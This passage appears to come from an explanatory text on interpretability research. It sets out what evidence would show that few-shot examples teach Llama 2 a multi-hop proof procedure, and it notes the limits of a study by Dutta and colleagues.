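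To show that examples had taught a procedure, researchers would need to find a computation that the model performs only when given examples. Removing that computation would also have to make the model fail on both three-hop proofs, like those in the prompt, and eight-hop proofs. Dutta and colleagues used problems that Llama 2 could already solve with a few examples, and they did not test longer problems.
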